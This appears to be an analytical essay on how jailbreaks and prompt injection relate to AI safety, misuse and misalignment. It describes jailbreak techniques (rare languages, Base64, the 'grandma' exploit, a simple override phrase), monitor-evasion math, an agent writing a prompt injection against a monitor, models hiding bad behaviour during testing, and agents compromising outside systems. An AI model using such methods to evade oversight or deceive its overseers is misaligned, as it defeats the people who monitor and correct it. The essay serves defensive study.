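This result depends on how many answers the group needs. With 30 queries the chance of catching it falls to about 79%, and with ten it falls to 40%. Greenblatt doubts that one to 30 very good answers would be enough, but says this might be a crux. The number of groups matters too. If 200 groups tried and each had a 99.4% chance of being caught, about one would be expected to get through. He proposes responding to what happens, for instance by shutting down the service or strengthening the checks once the FBI has more than three open investigations.

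The calculation also assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker, which is its weakest point. A 5% average could mean that the monitors catch one group in twenty on its first query and never catch the rest, because the rest disguise their queries in a way that none of the monitors can detect. Boundary Point Jailbreaking later succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, which shows that one good technique can work nearly every time. Greenblatt mainly hopes that attackers won't be able to perfect such a disguise, since every failed attempt could get them banned. The risk of a ban should deter people who develop a jailbreak on the company's own service, but it does less to deter someone who buys a finished one.

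He proposes a practical test in which people who know both biology and language models, and have general knowledge of the system's defences, attack it. The company passes if making about 50 varied weapons queries gives the attackers a very high chance of being caught. Most published jailbreak tests instead measure whether the attacker gets the answers.

Hacking needs a different approach, because a company can't remove programming from its main model. Greenblatt points out that many thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far beyond human ability does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. To keep the damage below $100 million, he thinks the company could perhaps tolerate up to 100,000 criminal queries. Anthropic later acted against the hacktivist who had used Claude, but it couldn't undo his break-ins, which shows the weakness of waiting for evidence. That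 delay may be tolerable by Greenblatt's standard, but a similar delay with a biological weapon would not be.

Greenblatt notes that none of these measures works on a model that anyone can download, and that letting customers train a model further would also make monitoring harder, since they could teach it things the monitors don't know. His argument implies that making each model unbreakable is less important, but jailbreaks are still an AI safety issue because every part of the plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe that a jailbreak could help cause.

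### Can a model tell what its answer is for?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a more general case against looking for safety inside the model. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious page. The email may just say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. Nothing in this text is harmful, and the model never sees the malicious page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

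Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in other fields. Someone making a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They cite research that found true but misleading social media posts did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

They conclude that defences should focus mainly on the point where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want developers to judge a model by the risk it adds beyond existing tools, which is also the comparison that matters when assessing a single jailbreak.

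Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is about misuse that needs no jailbreak, though people sometimes cite it as showing that jailbreaks don't matter. They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and think their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. They also make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children, and want models to refuse to produce them. If they are right, a model that no one could jailbreak would still be open to misuse.

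Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or in how people use it, and that blanket rules against either kind are unhelpful. That seems right, and where a measure belongs depends on how much of the danger is visible in the request. A model can recognise a detailed question about spreading a nerve agent without knowing who is asking, but not a phishing email that looks like office correspondence.

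Agents also change the argument, because an agent that breaks into a network has access to far more evidence of the crime than a chatbot that writes one email, including the names of the machines, the stolen files and the results of each step. But the attacker still supplies much of the explanation, which can be false, as it was when a man persuaded Gemini that he was in a hacking competition. An agent may lack information or fail to tell which information is true, and a jailbreak can exploit the second problem.

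### What could a hijacked agent do?

An attacker who takes over an agent can use whatever the agent can use. Lin and colleagues compare this to a hacker who takes control of a self-driving car. The break-in is a security failure and the crash that follows is a safety failure, but the distinction doesn't matter to the passengers. If an agent can pay invoices, change medical records or run equipment, a planted command could let an attacker do those things too.

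However, whoever gave the agent those powers could have given it fewer. The few confirmed injections with real victims have also been closer to ordinary cybercrime than to catastrophe, so it makes sense to class most planted commands with other attacks on business software. Showing that injection is a risk on a larger scale would require evidence that companies are giving agents powers that could cause irreversible harm, and that an attacker could use those powers through text the agents read.

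These attacks could do more harm than an ordinary break-in for two reasons. An attacker may be able to reuse one working command against thousands of copies of a model at the same time, and companies increasingly use models to guard other systems, including other models. Lin and colleagues point out that an emergency shutdown mechanism is a safety measure that itself needs protection from attackers. So does a model that monitors an agent for signs of trouble. It has to read what the agent writes, and if it follows instructions in that text, it can fail when it is needed. Thacker's log analyst has the same weakness.

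### Do jailbreaks show that trained values are shallow?

Some people think jailbreaks matter for safety even when nobody gets hurt, because of what they reveal about training. The fullest version of the argument is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. It can fail because the training rewards the wrong thing (outer misalignment), or because the training rewards the right thing but the model learns something else that happened to earn the same rewards (inner misalignment).

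Suppose developers want a model never to help with poisoning, and they train it on thousands of examples in English. The model might learn that rule, or it might learn only to refuse English sentences that mention poison. If it learned the second rule, it would perform perfectly in training but fail to refuse a request in Zulu.

The post challenges alignment by default, the idea that human values appear so often in training text that a capable model will pick them up naturally, so alignment should be fairly easy. If so, a rule against helping people cause obvious and serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, because it is simple and common in the training text, and companies have spent years and a lot of money reinforcing it. The post considers only clear cases, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. No one rewarded the model for giving that recipe, which rules out outer misalignment,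 and the model has read enough to know that giving it is wrong. Yet people have obtained such answers by putting the request in the past tense, in a rare language or inside a data file. The post infers that the model learned a set of narrow substitutes for the rule.

Some models seem to know a rule and break it anyway. The author argues that this doesn't fit the sceptical view that jailbreaks are merely a failure of adversarial robustness, in which the model has the right values but clever inputs can confuse it. If a model still recognises a disguised request as harmful while answering it, the disguise hasn't hidden the harm.

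There is some evidence of this separation between recognising and acting. The model that Dong and colleagues studied often recognised the risk in a planted command but did nothing to guard against it. This doesn't show that the model has the wrong values, because competing objectives, such as being helpful and refusing harm, could also explain it, just as a person who knows he should stop eating may still take another biscuit.

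One reader of the post objected that a language model is like a theatre company. It can play many characters, and developers train it to play a helpful and harmless assistant. In a DAN jailbreak it plays a different character, so the assistant itself may still be well aligned. The reader's point was that alignment describes individual characters better than the whole model. The author accepted this, but replied that people have to deal with the whole model. Alignment by default requires that developers can easily train a good character and easily keep it in charge. He counts jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second claim and weaker evidence against the first.

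The same reader argued that in many other jailbreaks the assistant has been tricked. In the "grandma" exploit, the user says that his late grandmother used to recite a dangerous recipe to help him sleep. If that were true, he would already know the recipe, and repeating it to comfort him would do little harm. The assistant made a reasonable moral choice based on an absurd story. The trick's success might even be evidence of good values, since a moral excuse wouldn't work on a model without morals.

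How much of the evidence this explains depends on how often jailbreaks work by persuasion. A request encoded in Base64 offers no justification for complying. Forged reasoning worked almost as well when the argument was absurd, even though it looks like persuasion. The model may have been deceived about who was speaking, but not about whether the request was right. The reader himself noted that rewording a finely tuned jailbreak often weakens it, which suggests that its effect depends partly on its exact wording.

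Another objection is that attackers search for the worst input, whereas most fears about misalignment concern what a model will do when nobody has designed the input to trip it up. In the notation used for safety and security, a jailbreak reveals the maximum of L but little about the average, since one bad input in a billion is enough to make the maximum high. This objection is weaker for the old tricks, because translating a request into Zulu takes no search. If a rule fails under such a small change, it could well fail in ordinary but unfamiliar situations. Developers have since closed many of these gaps, and standard jailbreaks rarely work on newer models. The author expected some patching and says that a fix after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment was easy.

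The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that refusal training has often taught models something narrower than the rule their developers intended. It doesn't show that models have hidden aims. A jailbroken model usually does what the user asks, which is a different failure from scheming against the user. To support a stronger conclusion, researchers would have to show that easily jailbroken models also violate their trained values more often when no one is attacking them.

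*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training resembles the security measures engineers added to the internet after building it, which left gaps that attackers still use. The paper extends the comparison to loss of control and to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. These analogies don't prove that the three problems share a cause, but they explain why the researchers expect patches to keep failing. The researchers report that a simple phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

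### Are jailbreaks a form of control?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two of the best-known defenders of the optimistic view, write in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Developers steer a model with training, and users steer it with prompts. A user who jailbreaks a model is still making it do what he wants, so on this view a jailbreak is not evidence that AI systems will escape human control.

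Sam Marks answered them in the comments under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). In his example, a developer wants a model that never says anything racist, whatever the input, but a little pressure from a user makes it do so. Marks concludes that the developer has failed at alignment, even if the attacker has succeeded. He suggests that this happens partly because the model keeps habits from its earlier training, such as continuing a text plausibly, and that removing such habits is part of aligning it.

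Pope and Belrose are asking a different question about control than Marks is. They are right that a jailbreak doesn't show that a model has a will of its own, and Marks is right that it shows the developer's limits don't hold. The first point matters more to someone who fears that a model will turn against humanity, and the second to someone who wants a company to be able to promise that its model won't help terrorists. The difference is even clearer with prompt injection, where a stranger takes control from the user without the user knowing.

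A later comment by Belrose in the same discussion is another reason not to rely too heavily on the sentence. She says their general argument for optimism holds as long as developers can adjust a model's internal workings directly, as opposed to relying on rewards and punishments or on prompts. Jailbreaking controls a model through prompts, so it isn't the kind of control their argument mainly depends on. But she adds that even with prompts alone, people would be better able to control AI systems than to control other people, because they can run many experiments.

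Some people who expect a catastrophe agree that jailbreaks are irrelevant. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply to Pope and Belrose, says that people worried about existential risk don't use jailbreaks to argue that AI is hard to control. The LessWrong post shows that at least one of them now makes that argument.

Pope and Belrose's defenders add that a jailbreak needs a human attacker. Misuse is harm a person does with an AI system, while misalignment is a system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other. The remedies also differ. In *Buck's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris lists robust refusals as one way to stop users from doing catastrophic harm, but says that other threats, such as a government leader or the head of an AI company using AI to seize power, need other solutions. Someone who controls a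 model's training wouldn't need to jailbreak it. Greenblatt likewise expects the solutions to misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate.

The attacker doesn't have to be human. During the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, an agent running Mythos 5 wrote its own prompt injection, though the attempt failed. A misaligned agent might use the same method on the model assigned to monitor it, in which case resistance to injection would be part of the defence against misalignment. One attempt doesn't show how likely this is.

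### Do the same limits work against both?

A position between the two camps focuses on which actions a system must block, whatever causes them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that its requirements apply whether a forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, a model's own mistake or misaligned objectives. An agent without permission to delete a company's records can't delete them, whether a hacker is manipulating it or it is acting on its own. The paper even treats the model as a possible attacker of the software that confines it. This precaution became more than theoretical in 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face with no outside attacker directing them.

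Researchers who study misalignment have developed similar designs. AI control, an approach that Redwood Research helped to develop, aims to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to deceive its overseers. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes tests in which GPT-4 stood in for such a model. Greenblatt thinks the style of work he proposes against bioterrorism carries over well to AI control. In both cases, the designer assumes that one model can't be trusted and looks for ways to use other models to catch it.

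The overlap is real but partial, as a comparison of the main defences makes clear.

| Defence | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent | Jailbreaking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Help only if the harm requires a tool |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | Can prevent the hijack | No help if the aim is the model's own | No help, because the text is the user's |
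| Planning before reading outside text | Protects the plan | No help if the planner is misaligned | Little help |
| Classifiers for dangerous content | Miss most planted commands | Catch only that kind of content | The main defence |
| Suspending accounts | Punishes the victim | No help | Makes repeated attempts harder |

CaMeL defends against prompt injection by separating planning from reading, but this protects the user only if the planner is aligned. A misaligned planner can put a harmful step in the program itself, and CaMeL's interpreter will carry it out unless a separate policy forbids it. Defences that track where text came from don't help when the danger comes from the trusted part of the system.

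A misaligned model could also deliberately behave well during testing. Williams-King and colleagues compare it to malware that behaves well when it detects that it is on a security researcher's test machine. Some ransomware also checks its surroundings, and does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. A capable model might look for clues such as a missing internet connection and save its bad behaviour for real use. An agent vulnerable to prompt injection can also pass tests if nobody tries the right injection, but it isn't deliberately hiding the problem.

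For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, Williams-King and colleagues want formal methods, which means mathematical proof that software meets its specification. They mention NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced its errors to 0.01 per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. Such effort is more realistic for a small reference monitor than for a language model, which is one reason to put the limits outside the model. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a modest claim for such limits and does not try to remove deception from models or answer broader questions about existential risk. No permission system can tell whether an agent is giving its user honest advice.

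### How do companies and official reports classify the attacks?

The leading companies treat prompt injection as a security problem in their joint publications. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the work between model developers and the businesses that deploy agents. Developers have continuing work to do on prompt injection, tools and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something in an agent's memory. Businesses can use established controls such as sandboxing. In its own work, OpenAI has called the ability to rank instructions a core safety property, so the same company can use the security label in one document and the safety label in another.

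Companies' safety work on jailbreaks concentrates on the most serious kinds of misuse. Anthropic's strongest classifiers guard against questions about weapons, and its draft severity scale excludes jailbreaks that add nothing to what an attacker can already do. Neither measure is meant for jailbreaks that just make a chatbot swear.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) discusses prompt injection under the topic of safeguards. It reports that success rates for prompt injection fell as training improved, but it does not recommend a single cure. Instead, it describes how developers combine protections during training, during use and through monitoring afterward, so that one failure matters less. These layers are meant to guard against both misuse and malfunction. This approach is close to the middle position on limits.

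More than 100 experts contributed to the next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report mentions prompt injection as a way to get round technical safeguards that are otherwise improving, and describes models that anyone can download as particularly vulnerable. Others describe jailbreaking in much the same way. The report separates malicious use from malfunctions and puts loss of control with the malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A jailbreak for weapons advice plainly belongs under malicious use. An indirect injection is harder to place, because the attacker is malicious but the user is not, and from the user's point of view the system has malfunctioned.
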